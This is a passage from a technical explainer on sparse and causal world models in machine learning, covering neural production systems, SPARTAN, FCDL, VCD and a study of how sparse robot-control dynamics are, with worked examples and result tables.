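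Suppose three identical balls are on a line. Ball A rolls at 2 metres per second towards ball B, which is at rest 0.15 metres ahead, and ball C is at rest a metre beyond B. Within the next tenth of a second, A hits B, stops, and passes its speed to B. The parallel version has a collision rule and a wall rule, and the collision rule has learned to output the context ball's velocity minus the ball's own. The scores below are invented and leave out the noise.

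| Ball | Velocity | Collision | Wall | Null | Context | Change | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | **3.0** | 0.5 | 1.0 | B | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | **2.0** | −1.0 | 1.2 | A | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | **1.5** | – | – | 0 |

The step uses five of the nine possible links, the same five as the true local graph. In the sequential version, the same rule would give the wrong result. If the network updates B first, B is already moving at 2 metres per second when the network updates A, so the change for A is 2 − 2 = 0 and both balls keep rolling. Training would have to find a rule that accounts for the update order.

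The example also has a difficulty, because a rule's score depends only on the ball's own slot. The network uses the other balls only when it picks the context. B and C are both at rest, so their scores can differ only if B's slot already contains some information about the approaching ball, perhaps from the part of the image around B.

### What the rules learned and predicted

Didolkar and colleagues gave the network images of handwritten digits, each with an instruction to shift the digit up or down or rotate it left or right. The network used a different rule for each of the four operations, with no mix-ups in 20,000 cases.

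In a second task, the network had to add or subtract the coordinates of two points without being given the name of the operation. Again, each of four rules handled one operation. But the network had access to the correct answer when it picked the rule, although the rule itself did not, so the result shows that the rules separate but not that the network could predict which operation would come next. With a fifth rule, the separation was less clean. The most-used rule for addition along the first axis handled 70 per cent of those cases, and the most-used rule for addition along the second handled 66 per cent.

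The clearest test of sparse interaction used videos of four bouncing balls for training and videos of six to eight for testing. Its score measures how well the predicted masks separate the balls, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Four balls | Six to eight balls |
|---|---|---|
| SCOFF | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SCOFF with a better encoder | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| NPS, parallel | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| NPS, sequential | 0.85 | 0.36 |

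Most of the gain on four balls comes from the encoder, which adds the repeated competition of Slot Attention. Sequential NPS improves on it only slightly with four balls, but more clearly with extra balls. These results are averages of two runs.

The parallel version did better on stacks of three blocks, where every block touches another. Its error was about the same as a dense model's when predictions were as long as those in training (1.250 against 1.254), and lower when they were twice as long (5.4 against 6.4). The sequential version had a higher error than the dense model at the training length. Didolkar and colleagues explain that the parallel version suits environments with frequent contact and the sequential version suits those with rare contact, and they admit that the user has to know in advance which kind applies. On the stacks, the parallel version worked best with two rules and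 the sequential version with four, and adding more rules made the predictions worse.

The last group of tests replaced the graph network in C-SWM with NPS and left the rest of the model unchanged. In Pong, the share of ten-step predictions that matched the right state rose from 7.3 to 15.6 per cent. In Space Invaders it rose from 14.7 to 21.4 per cent, but the dense graph network did better on single-step predictions, with 68.8 per cent against 61.3. Updating few objects seems to help mainly by keeping errors from building up over several steps.

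### A colour that depends on several objects

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested NPS in a case that suits it poorly. They used a version of their colour-changing environment in which one object's colour depends on several others. The environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. An action sets one object's colour, and the objects that depend on it then change colour according to fixed probability tables.

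One context object cannot supply enough information in such a case. Suppose colours are numbered 0 to 4, and an object with three parents takes the sum of their numbers modulo 5. The action sets the first parent to 3, and the others are at 4 and 1, so the sum is 8 and the new colour is 3. A model given the action and the second parent as context can compute that the first two add up to 7, but the third parent could have any colour, so all five new colours remain possible.

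The comparison model, CDL, learns a fixed causal graph by testing each dependency for conditional independence. Wang and colleagues tested both models on familiar states and on states with object positions unlike any in training. Positions never affect colours here, so a model with the right dependencies should do equally well on both.

| Colours predicted correctly | CDL | NPS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar states | 97.3% | 88.0% |
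| Unseen positions | 97.3% | 35.7% |

Their first explanation is that NPS can take only one parent into account. Their second is that it picks the parent according to the current state, so an unseen value can lead it to the wrong object.

Familiar states contain no unseen values, so the 9.3-point gap for NPS on those states must have another cause, plausibly the limit of one parent. That limit is the same in both tests, so it cannot by itself explain the further fall of 52.3 points.

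An object's position can make the network choose the wrong parent. Suppose the score of each candidate for context is its colour match plus 0.01 times its position. The true parent has a match of 3 and an unrelated object has 1. Positions in training are close to zero, so the second term hardly matters and removing it would barely reduce the error. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues drew the unseen positions from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000. If the unrelated object moves to position 1,000, its score rises to 11, and the model still has only one link, but to that object instead of the parent.

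But the test does not show that wrong choices cause the whole drop in performance. The chosen rule receives everything in both slots, including positions, so an unseen position can make the prediction wrong even if the network picks the right parent. Dense models fail on unfamiliar positions in the same way. To separate errors in the choice from errors in the rule, one could give NPS the correct parent, or hide the positions from the choice but not from the rule.

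The gap on familiar states could also come partly from rule sharing, since each dependent object has its own probability table and NPS has to fit all the tables with shared rules. Wang and colleagues report no version with two context objects, which would test their explanation directly. Applying rules repeatedly might also loosen the limit, since the network could update the same object several times with a different context each time.

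### When the true graph depends on the state

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge an advantage of choosing links based on the current state. The global graph needs an arrow from the robot's hand to an object on the table because the hand can move the object, but the local graph needs that arrow only while the hand holds the object. A model that chooses its links at each step can omit the arrow the rest of the time.

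A fixed graph brings no benefit when every object can affect every other. In a grid world of five blocks with different weights, a heavy block can push a lighter one. The environment's designers drew arrows only from heavier to lighter blocks, and Didolkar and colleagues describe its interactions as involving two blocks at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that a light block at the edge of the grid, or two light blocks in a row, can stop a heavy one. Every block can therefore affect every other, so the correct global graph is dense, and their method learns a dense model. NPS predicted better than a graph network in the same kind of environment, even with a single rule.

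*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches in a colour task where the true graph changes with the state. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on unfamiliar states in one of the paper's two settings, as the number of objects with noisy values rises.

| Model | Links between objects | 2 noisy | 4 noisy | 6 noisy |
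|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | All pairs | 36.3 | 25.8 | 21.6 |
| NPS | One partner, chosen at each step | 40.6 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| CDL | One fixed graph | 35.6 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| FCDL | A graph for each type of state | 57.8 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| MCG | A graph for each type of state | 63.2 | 50.5 | 50.0 |

MCG, the paper's own model, assigns each state to one of a limited number of learned types and uses a separate graph for each type, an approach it takes from the earlier FCDL. The difference between MCG and FCDL is small compared with the spread between runs, but both beat the fixed graph throughout. NPS beats the fixed graph with two noisy objects but falls far behind it with six, where it scores little better than the graph network. So letting the graph vary with the state helps in this task, but picking one partner by attention works poorly when many objects have unfamiliar values.

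*Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues, 2023) addressed the limit of one partner differently. Its model, RSM, updates the slots one after another. For each slot, attention over all slots, including those already updated, produces a short summary vector. The network uses this summary and the slot itself to choose exactly one of five to seven functions, which then predicts the change in the slot. The choice of function can therefore take the other objects into account, unlike in NPS. When the researchers hid the summary during this choice, the network assigned the same function to four of the five objects.

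RSM was tested on PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles in which the player places a ball so that two other objects touch. The scores measure how quickly a planner solves the puzzles with each model.

| Puzzles | NPS | SlotFormer | RSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 80.5 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| New types | 42.6 | 42.5 | 57.4 |

In video prediction, NPS did poorly when objects were close together or collided rapidly. This fits the idea that one partner is too few when several objects touch. But RSM gains its flexibility by giving up sparse links, because every object contributes to the summary.

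### Predicting which objects will move

A choice of what changes is simpler than a choice of what interacts. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, studied it in September 2026 with a simulated robot that pushes boxes on a table. For each box $i$, a small network called the gate outputs $g_i$, which is 1 if it expects the box to move in this step and 0 otherwise. A second network outputs a change $\Delta_i$ in position and angle. The prediction is

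$$\hat p_i^{\,t+1} = p_i^{\,t} + g_i\,\Delta_i,$$

so a box with a closed gate keeps exactly its old position. Both networks have the same parameters for every box. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(g, m^*) + \lambda_\Delta\, m^* \lVert \Delta - \Delta^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_s\, \bar g.$$

The first term is a classification error between the gates and the true list $m^*$ of boxes that moved. The second trains the predicted changes for those boxes only. The third penalizes the average gate value $\bar g$, so the gates open less often.

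The gate makes only the output sparse. It receives the box's own state, the robot's position, the action and a combined summary of all the other boxes, so whether a box moves may depend on any of them. This design is closest to activation sparsity.

The gated model had an error 2.5 to 4.6 times lower than a dense network that predicts all positions at once, with about a tenth of the parameters. Thakkar and colleagues also compared it with predicting that nothing moves, and built up the design one part at a time. The table gives the average error per box in one training run, on steps in which something moved.

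| Boxes | Dense | Shared network for each box | Predicting changes instead of positions | With gate | Nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.239 | 0.221 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.318 | 0.194 | 0.171 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.354 | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The gate brings the largest single improvement, but the full model is only about as good as a prediction of no change. For the boxes that moved, its error was 0.312 with three boxes and 0.466 with eight, compared with 0.348 and 0.470 for predicting no change. The full model's advantage over the dense model comes from the boxes that stayed still.

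A model can have a low average error even if it misses the only object that moves. Suppose one of eight boxes moves by 0.64 and the others stay put. Predicting no change gives an average error of 0.64 / 8 = 0.08. A model that predicts the moving box perfectly but shifts each of the other seven by 0.1 has a higher average error of 0.7 / 8, or about 0.09.

Thakkar and colleagues then gave the model the true list of moving boxes in place of its gates. The error on those boxes hardly changed (0.314 against 0.312 with three boxes), so the model's error comes from predicting how far a box moves, not from identifying which boxes move.

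The errors grew when the models predicted 20 steps ahead from their own outputs. With five boxes, the error was 0.293 for the gated model, 1.097 for the dense model and 0.180 for predicting no change. The gated model had a higher error than predicting no change at every number of boxes.

Thakkar and colleagues also used the models to plan how to push one of three boxes to a goal. At first both the gated and the dense model failed every time. The planner tested situations in which the boxes were almost at rest, unlike those in the training data, and the gates stayed closed. The researchers attribute this to the gate's inputs, which included each box's velocity. After they removed the velocities, added information about contact and trained on more varied data, the gated model succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts, against 15 per cent for random actions and none for the dense model. The same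 planner succeeded every time when it used the true simulator instead of a learned model.

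## Penalising connections to learn a sparse graph

A neural production system has sparse interactions because its designer allows each object only one partner. Other models start training with every connection available and add a fixed penalty to the training loss for each one they keep, so training keeps a connection only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty. Training then produces a graph as well as a predictor, and researchers can compare the graph with the true causal graph.

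### The cost of an edge

These models minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{prediction loss}] + \lambda\,|G|,$$

where $|G|$ is the number of edges in the graph $G$ and $\lambda$ is the cost of one edge. Suppose that the robot in the room with two doors now pushes them at random hours, so that the push and the clock vary independently. With invented losses, the totals might be:

| Model | Edges | Prediction loss | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.5 |
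|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 6.10 |
| True graph | 5 | 0.10 | **0.15** | 2.60 |
| True graph without the push on door B | 4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 2.40 |
| No edges | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

At the low penalty, the true graph has the lowest total, because the dense model's seven extra edges don't improve its predictions. At the high penalty, the best model has no edges, so its predictions don't depend on its inputs. Training also removes any real influence that lowers the loss by less than $\lambda$, the penalty per edge.

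The penalty applies the same rule to variables that are not causes. Wang's lecture slides *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguish true causes from Granger causes, which are any inputs that improve the predictions. Umbrella sales, for example, help to predict rain but do not cause it. An edge penalty amounts to Granger's criterion with a minimum required improvement, so it removes useless inputs but keeps useful ones that are not causes. On the robot's morning data, it therefore does not favour either the push or the clock.

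Gradient descent cannot minimise a count, because a count changes in whole steps. The usual solution gives each possible edge a probability $\sigma(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. At each training step, the model draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise for each edge, and multiplies the corresponding input by the result. The penalty is then the expected number of edges, which changes smoothly with each $\alpha$. If all twelve values of $\alpha$ in the room start at 0, the expected number is 6. If training moves $\alpha$ to 4 for the five real edges and to −4 for the other seven, the expected number falls to 5 × 0.982 + 7 × 0.018, or about 5.04.

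### One graph for all states

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, built a world model, VCD, around a single graph of this kind. An encoder turns each observation into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, which serve as the variables. Each variable has its own small network, which predicts its next value from the inputs that the graph allows:

$$p(z^t \mid z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i\big(z^t_i \mid M_i \odot [z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}]\big).$$

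The mask $M_i$ contains a 1 for each parent of variable $i$ and a 0 for everything else. The operator $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a 0 erases the corresponding input. Each variable also has its own recurrent memory, because a memory shared by all variables could bring back information that the mask had blocked.

VCD learns from one undisturbed environment and several altered ones, in which for example a spring is stronger or a particle heavier. A second mask records which mechanisms differ in each environment. Where its entry is 0, the model reuses the shared mechanism, and where it is 1, the model learns a separate one. Training maximises

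$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_k - \lambda_G|G| - \lambda_I|I|\big].$$

$\mathrm{ELBO}_k$ measures how well the model fits the data from environment $k$. It is high if the model can reconstruct the observations and its predicted states agree with those that the encoder infers from the next observation. $|G|$ is the number of edges, and $|I|$ is the number of mechanisms that the model treats as altered. The penalty on $|I|$ implements the sparse-change hypothesis by penalising each mechanism that the model learns anew. Lei and colleagues also assume that a change alters how a variable responds to its parents but not which parents it has, that variables do not affect each other within one time step, and that the same state always produces the same kind of observation.

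VCD was tested on four particles that attract or repel each other in a plane, with an outside force acting on one of them. It was trained on 2,000 recorded sequences from each of six environments, one undisturbed and five altered. One version of the task supplied mixtures of the true positions, and the other supplied images. When one copy of RSSM, a standard world model, had to cover all six environments, it learned only their average behaviour. VCD predicted about as well as separate RSSM models trained for each environment when given mixtures of positions, and better than them when given images.

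The penalty also affected what the variables represented. In the image experiment, one VCD variable represented the horizontal position of one particle. The corresponding RSSM variable followed the same particle, but not along either axis of the image. Hitting a side wall reverses only a particle's horizontal motion, so a model with horizontal and vertical coordinates can treat the two separately, while one with tilted coordinates needs extra edges between them.

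In a new environment that restricted one particle's movement, VCD identified the one affected variable from a single recorded sequence and relearned only that variable's mechanism. Lei and colleagues report that the graphs it learned were sparse.

A single graph helps little in billiards, because the global graph connects every pair of balls and the penalty cannot remove any arrows. The mask also has a fixed size, so it cannot handle scenes such as traffic, where the number of vehicles changes.

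### Graphs that change with the state

The same objective can apply to local graphs. Instead of counting the edges of one graph, the model chooses a graph $G(s)$ for each state $s$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{prediction loss}(s) + \lambda\,|G(s)|\big].$$

As Wang notes, the global graph is the union of the local graphs over all states and actions, so it has at least as many edges as each of them. With ten billiard balls, the global graph has 100 edges, including one from each ball to itself. If one pair of balls touches in one step out of ten, the local graphs have only 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2 edges on average. A model whose graph changes with the state is therefore penalised for about a tenth as many edges and can predict just as well.

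Pitis and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer in simple environments and read the local graph off its attention weights, treating every weight above some threshold as an edge. Lei and colleagues, who developed VCD and then SPARTAN, argue that this method fails in general, because a transformer can predict perfectly while giving its largest weights to irrelevant objects.

Suppose that door A depends only on the push, but the attention weights are 0.2 for the push, 0.3 for door B and 0.5 for the clock. If the values of door B and the clock are zero, the output is 0.2 times the value of the push, and the next layer can multiply it by five to make an exact prediction. But no threshold on the weights keeps only the edge from the push, because that edge has the smallest weight. A threshold of 0.25 deletes the one real edge and keeps the two false ones, and a threshold of 0.1 keeps all three.

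### How SPARTAN opens and closes links

SPARTAN is a transformer with one token per object. It draws its yes-or-no mask from the queries and keys:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big).$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of object $i$, $k_j$ is the key of object $j$, and $A_{ij} = 1$ means that $i$ may read from $j$. The model multiplies each attention weight by $A_{ij}$. In the earlier attention example for door A, the dot products were 4 for the push, 2 for door B and 0 for the clock, so these links would be open with probabilities 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. To close the link to the clock, training has to make its dot product clearly negative. At −4, the link is open 2 per cent of the time.

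Because the queries and keys come from the current state, the graph can change from one step to the next. An hour that never occurred in training could therefore change the clock's key and open a link that was closed throughout training, which cannot happen with a fixed mask.

Closing a link in one layer is not enough, because transformers stack several layers and information can take a detour. Suppose that door B reads from the clock in the first layer and door A reads from door B in the second. Door A then receives information about the clock, although no layer links the two directly. SPARTAN tracks such routes with a path matrix, which for $L$ layers is

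$$\bar A = (A^{L} + \mathbb{I})\cdots(A^2 + \mathbb{I})(A^1 + \mathbb{I}).$$

$A^l$ contains the open links in layer $l$. The identity matrix $\mathbb{I}$ is there because every object carries its own state from one layer to the next. The entry $\bar A_{ij}$ is the number of routes from object $j$ to object $i$, and $j$ counts as a local parent of $i$ if there is at least one. In the example with two layers, the path matrix is:

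| Reads from → | Door A | Door B | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the top right corner marks the indirect path. If the penalty covered only the links within each layer, it would count two links and omit the third dependency.

SPARTAN's penalty is the sum of all entries in this matrix, so it counts routes instead of arrows. If door A reads from the push in all three layers, that single arrow adds three times as much to the penalty as it would if the link were open in only one layer. This encourages the network to use one route per dependency.

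*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* later applied the penalty to a network that generates a system's trajectory from its physical parameters, and used the path matrix to identify which parameters affect which parts of the system.

### A target for the error instead of a fixed cost

Lei and colleagues found that SPARTAN was sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$, and that a high value led to a model without any connections, as in the last row of the table of costs. They therefore changed the problem. The model minimises the number of routes on the condition that its prediction loss does not exceed a target $\tau$, which they set to the loss of a fully connected model:

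$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar A|\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{prediction loss}] - \tau\big).$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ multiplies the error rather than the edges, and it changes during training. If the target loss is 0.10 and the actual loss is 0.30, $\lambda$ grows and accuracy dominates training. Once the loss falls below 0.10, $\lambda$ shrinks and the model starts to prune edges. In the paper's training curves, the number of edges first rises as the model learns to predict, then gradually falls while the error stays about the same.

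This approach avoids having to guess the right penalty, but it assumes that removing non-causal edges does not make predictions worse. That assumption can fail if the state leaves out a cause. For example, a model whose inputs include an espresso machine's barometer reading but not its boiler pressure needs the barometer to match the dense model's error, so it will keep the barometer's non-causal edge.

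### What SPARTAN's graphs and predictions were like

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of the game Pong with altered rules, such as a ball that follows curved paths, and on CREATE, which simulates balls that interact with walls, ladders and cannons. They also tested it on the Waymo Open Dataset of real traffic, where the model uses about 50 vehicle tracks and 800 lines on the map to predict where one vehicle will go.

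They compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer, whose graph they obtained by thresholding, and with a model that learns one global graph. They measured the error of each graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one must add, remove or reverse to obtain the correct graph. A third measure tested reliance on irrelevant objects directly. For each object, they removed from the scene everything that was not one of its true parents and measured how much the prediction error changed, in either direction. The error of a model with exactly the right dependencies would not change.

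| Data | Model | Prediction error | Graph error | Change after removing non-causal objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 24.5% |
| Pong | Transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 1,140.2% |
| Pong | Global graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 22.2% |
| CREATE | SPARTAN | 246.6 | 1.17 | 28.6% |
| CREATE | Transformer | 265.5 | 6.29 | 138.2% |
| CREATE | Global graph | 277.4 | 8.77 | 73.6% |
| Traffic | SPARTAN | 0.52 | 6.84 | 13.9% |
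| Traffic | Transformer | 0.51 | 10.6 | 32.8% |

The prediction errors of SPARTAN and the transformer differ by at most 7 per cent, but in the two simulations the transformer's graph error is four to five times SPARTAN's. The gap is that large even with the best possible threshold for the transformer, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true graphs. A low prediction error on familiar data is therefore very weak evidence that a model has the right graph.

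The removal test separates the models much more clearly. The transformer's error in Pong changed by more than a factor of ten when irrelevant objects were removed. One of the false edges it learned ran from the score to the ball. The global graph did as well as SPARTAN in Pong, where the true graph hardly changes over time, but not in CREATE, where objects interact only occasionally. In traffic, a simpler method, letting each vehicle or line attend only to its nearest neighbours, reduced the change to 25.5 per cent, still well above SPARTAN's 13.9. Distance is a poor guide to relevance on a road, since a car far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a close one in the opposite lane.

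SPARTAN's own error still changed by 14 to 29 per cent, so it still relied somewhat on irrelevant objects. It also received its input already separated into objects, an advantage a robot would lack. In the two simulations, Lei and colleagues supplied the true outline of every object and encoded each object separately, so no slot could mix two objects. The traffic data came as a list of vehicles and lines, and the "true" graphs for it were human annotators' labels, which the researchers describe as subjective.

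The simulations were also fairly easy tests of the penalty. In CREATE, objects start at random positions and orientations, which removes many of the coincidences that could make a wrong edge useful. None of the three datasets contained a deliberately misleading cue like the clock in the robot's morning routine.

SPARTAN can also represent changes in the rules. It learns a token for each training environment and treats it like another object, so a path from that token to the ball means that the environment alters the ball's behaviour. To adapt SPARTAN to an unfamiliar environment, the researchers kept the network fixed and searched for a new token that best fit five recorded sequences. SPARTAN had lower errors than both alternatives, including on combinations of changes that it had not seen together. The researchers expect the method to fail on entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports,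 because no token may correspond to it.

### From "local causation" to "what matters"

Lei and colleagues show that the learned graphs resemble the true ones in these environments, but they make no theoretical claims about whether the data determine the right local graphs (identifiability) when the set of objects varies between scenes.

The paper's wording changed in a way that fits this limit. The 2024 version was titled *SPARTAN: A Sparse Transformer Learning Local Causation*, and its abstract described a model that "learns local causal structures between entities in a scene". Lei and colleagues published the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025 as *SPARTAN: A Sparse Transformer World Model Attending to What Matters*. The new abstract replaces causal structures and causal models with "context-dependent interaction structures" and "interaction graphs".

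The new abstract still mentions learning "local causal graphs" that reflect how objects interact, but the new title is closer to what an edge penalty achieves. The penalty finds the inputs that matter for prediction, which in environments like CREATE are mostly the causes.

A much larger model applies a softer version of the penalty. *CausalWAM* (2026) adapts Cosmos 3, a model that predicts both a robot's surroundings and its actions. A new component picks the $k$ tokens that are most relevant to the next action, and the training loss adds

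$$\lambda\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} w_j\Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.01,$$

where $w_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. With $k = 2$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. This charges for attention outside the chosen tokens but does not charge for the number of tokens, which the designer fixes. By default the network also keeps its original dense path to the part that chooses actions, so other tokens can still influence the result. The penalty makes one path sparse without removing the dependencies on everything else.

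### A small set of local graphs

SPARTAN computes a new graph for every state. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes it unclear when a given graph applies and whether it will still be right in an unfamiliar state. Their model, FCDL, instead learns a short list of graphs, an approach Zhao and colleagues later adopted for MCG.

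They give the example of a self-driving car. Normally the traffic light determines whether the car should stop. If a pedestrian is on the road, the car has to stop whatever the light shows, so the light is irrelevant in those states. A model with a separate graph for those states can ignore the light there and use it everywhere else.

FCDL works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current state and action into a vector $h$.
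2. The model compares $h$ with a "codebook" of $K$ learned vectors and picks the nearest one. All states with the same nearest vector form a group.
3. A decoder turns this codebook vector into edge probabilities, from which the model draws a graph $A$.
4. The model predicts each variable's next value from only those inputs that $A$ allows.

The training loss is

$$-\log \hat p(s' \mid s, a; A) + \lambda\lVert A \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h] - e\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[e]\rVert^2.$$

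The first two terms are the prediction loss and a penalty on the edges, where $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the number of ones in $A$. The last two pull the chosen codebook vector $e$ and the encoder's output $h$ towards each other, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. Hwang and colleagues used 16 codebook vectors and $\lambda = 0.001$ throughout.

The edge penalty affects how states are grouped as well as the graphs. Grouping a home robot's states by whether a door is closed gives sparser graphs, because the robot can ignore everything in the next room when the door is closed. This grouping therefore has a lower total penalty than grouping by whether the lights are on, which doesn't make the graphs any sparser.

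Unlike SPARTAN, FCDL has identifiability theorems. For any division of the states into groups, if $\lambda$ is small enough, the graphs with the best score are the true local graphs. If the codebook has at least as many vectors as there are types of state, the best division also recovers those types, though one type may take up several vectors.

The theorems assume that the model observes all relevant variables, that influences run only from one time step to the next, and that every real dependency shows up statistically in the data. The robot's morning routine breaks the last assumption, because once the hour is known, the push gives no further information about the door. The theorems also apply only to the best possible solution, which ordinary training may not find.

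### When even the true global graph fails

Hwang and colleagues tested FCDL in a version of the colour-changing environment with ten objects, where every object can affect all later ones, so the global graph is as dense as possible. But when the first object is red, the graph becomes much sparser, and the first object is the only parent that still matters. During testing the first object was always red, and two, four or six of the objects had corrupted values. A model that has learned the sparse pattern can ignore those values. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the remaining objects, where guessing would get 20 per cent right.

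| Model | Graph | No corrupted objects | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | None | 88.3 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 32.4 |
| CDL | One learned graph | 89.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Oracle | The true global graph | 89.6 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| NCD | A new graph for each sample | 90.1 | 41.6 | 37.5 | 42.3 |
| FCDL | One of 16 graphs | 89.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 49.1 |

The "oracle" received the correct global graph but still did little better than the dense network when two objects were corrupted. Every edge in that graph is a real dependency in some states, but most are irrelevant while the first object is red. A model that depends only on true causal parents can therefore still fail when one of them takes an unusual value in a state where it has no effect.

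FCDL's advantage shrinks as more objects are corrupted, and its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for two corrupted objects. Part of the earlier comparison is also doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues list the same numbers for CDL, NPS and the graph network but lower numbers for FCDL, by 8.6, 9.2 and 1.4 points with two, four and six corrupted objects. Against FCDL's original numbers, their own model, MCG, would trail with two or four corrupted objects and lead by about a point with six.

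In a second test, a robot arm had to reach a moving ball. The ball was attracted to a box only if both were red, which marked them as magnetic. After training on both cases, the robot faced a non-magnetic pair with the box in an unfamiliar place, so it should have ignored the box. FCDL earned an average reward of 4.8, down from 8.5 in training, while every other model earned 0.9 to 1.3. NCD's graph for the non-magnetic case kept three of the six edges that should have been absent, and on the unfamiliar states it was entirely wrong.

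FCDL's results were broadly similar with 4 to 32 graphs in its list. With two, training was unstable, and the states often flipped between the two groups. With only one, FCDL becomes an ordinary global model. FCDL needs meaningful variables as input, so it cannot work directly from images.

### How sparse the true dynamics are

These methods are useful only if the environment has few dependencies, and most of the evidence for them comes from environments that researchers built to have sparse graphs. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues checked this assumption in *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025; AAAI 2026), using eight standard robot-control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah run.

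The simulator for these tasks can calculate derivatives of its own step function, which turns the current state and action into the next state. The derivative $\partial s'_j / \partial s_i$ is the rate at which variable $j$ in the next state changes as variable $i$ in the current state changes. In the room, the derivative of door A's next angle is 10 with respect to the push and 0 with respect to the clock. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives.

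Variable $i$ has no influence on $j$ exactly when the derivative of $j$ with respect to $i$ is zero in every state. A zero derivative in some states is not enough. For example, $y = x^2$ has a derivative of zero at $x = 0$ although $y$ depends on $x$. Since we cannot check every state, the share of derivatives that are zero in all the sampled states is an upper limit on the true share of missing edges.

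Pandaram and colleagues collected a million steps per task from trained agents and counted the derivatives that stayed below $10^{-12}$ throughout. An earlier version of the paper used a stricter limit of $10^{-15}$ and reported the same counts.

| Task | State variables | Possible edges between them | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 16 | 0 |
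| Cheetah running | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Reach a target with an arm | 4 | 16 | 3 (18.75%) |
| Spin an object with a finger | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Turn an object to a target | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker running | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Six-link swimmer | 16 | 256 | 30 (11.72%) |

Across all eight tasks, only 67 of the 1,072 possible edges between state variables (about 6 per cent) are missing. No derivative with respect to an action was always zero, so every action can affect every variable.

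A simple explanation fits the four tasks with missing edges. How far the cheetah has run probably doesn't affect how its legs move next, so its forward position has no effect on the other 17 variables. The same goes for the walker. The swimmer moves in two directions, and neither coordinate needs to affect the other 15 variables, which gives 30 missing edges. For the arm, the angle of the first joint plays the same role. These missing edges reflect that physics is the same everywhere on the track, and a designer could remove them by hand without learning a graph.

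Pandaram and colleagues conclude that a preference for sparse global graphs is unlikely to help in general. This applies most directly to models with a single mask, such as VCD. But their test is strict because it counts an influence of one part in a billion as an edge, while a learned model could safely ignore an influence that small. Each task also involves one connected body, sometimes with a single object, so most variables describe joints that pull on each other. A room with many separate objects would probably have a sparser graph.

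### Sparsity that comes and goes with contact

Local graphs fit these tasks much better. In the robotic finger tasks, about half of the derivatives are zero when the finger isn't touching the object, and almost none are zero when it is pushing the object. In the task where a string ties a ball to a cup, more derivatives are zero when the string is loose than when it is taut or the ball is in the cup. The cheetah's pattern of zeros changes with its stride, probably depending on which feet are on the ground.

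The share of derivatives that are zero takes only a few distinct values in each task, and it usually stays the same for several steps before jumping. In the version with the supplement, Pandaram and colleagues report that most derivatives that become zero stay zero for fewer than 50 steps, in episodes of up to 1,000. This resembles FCDL's short list of graphs more than a graph that changes freely at every step, although the study did not test FCDL or SPARTAN on these tasks. The data came only from trained agents, which visit a limited range of states, and less skilled agents might produce other patterns of contact.

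Pandaram and colleagues suggest tuning the sparsity penalty to produce roughly the average share of zeros in the true dynamics. That share is usually unknown outside a simulator, so it helps to avoid this tuning, and setting a target for the error, as SPARTAN does, is one way to do so.

### What an ordinary network recovers

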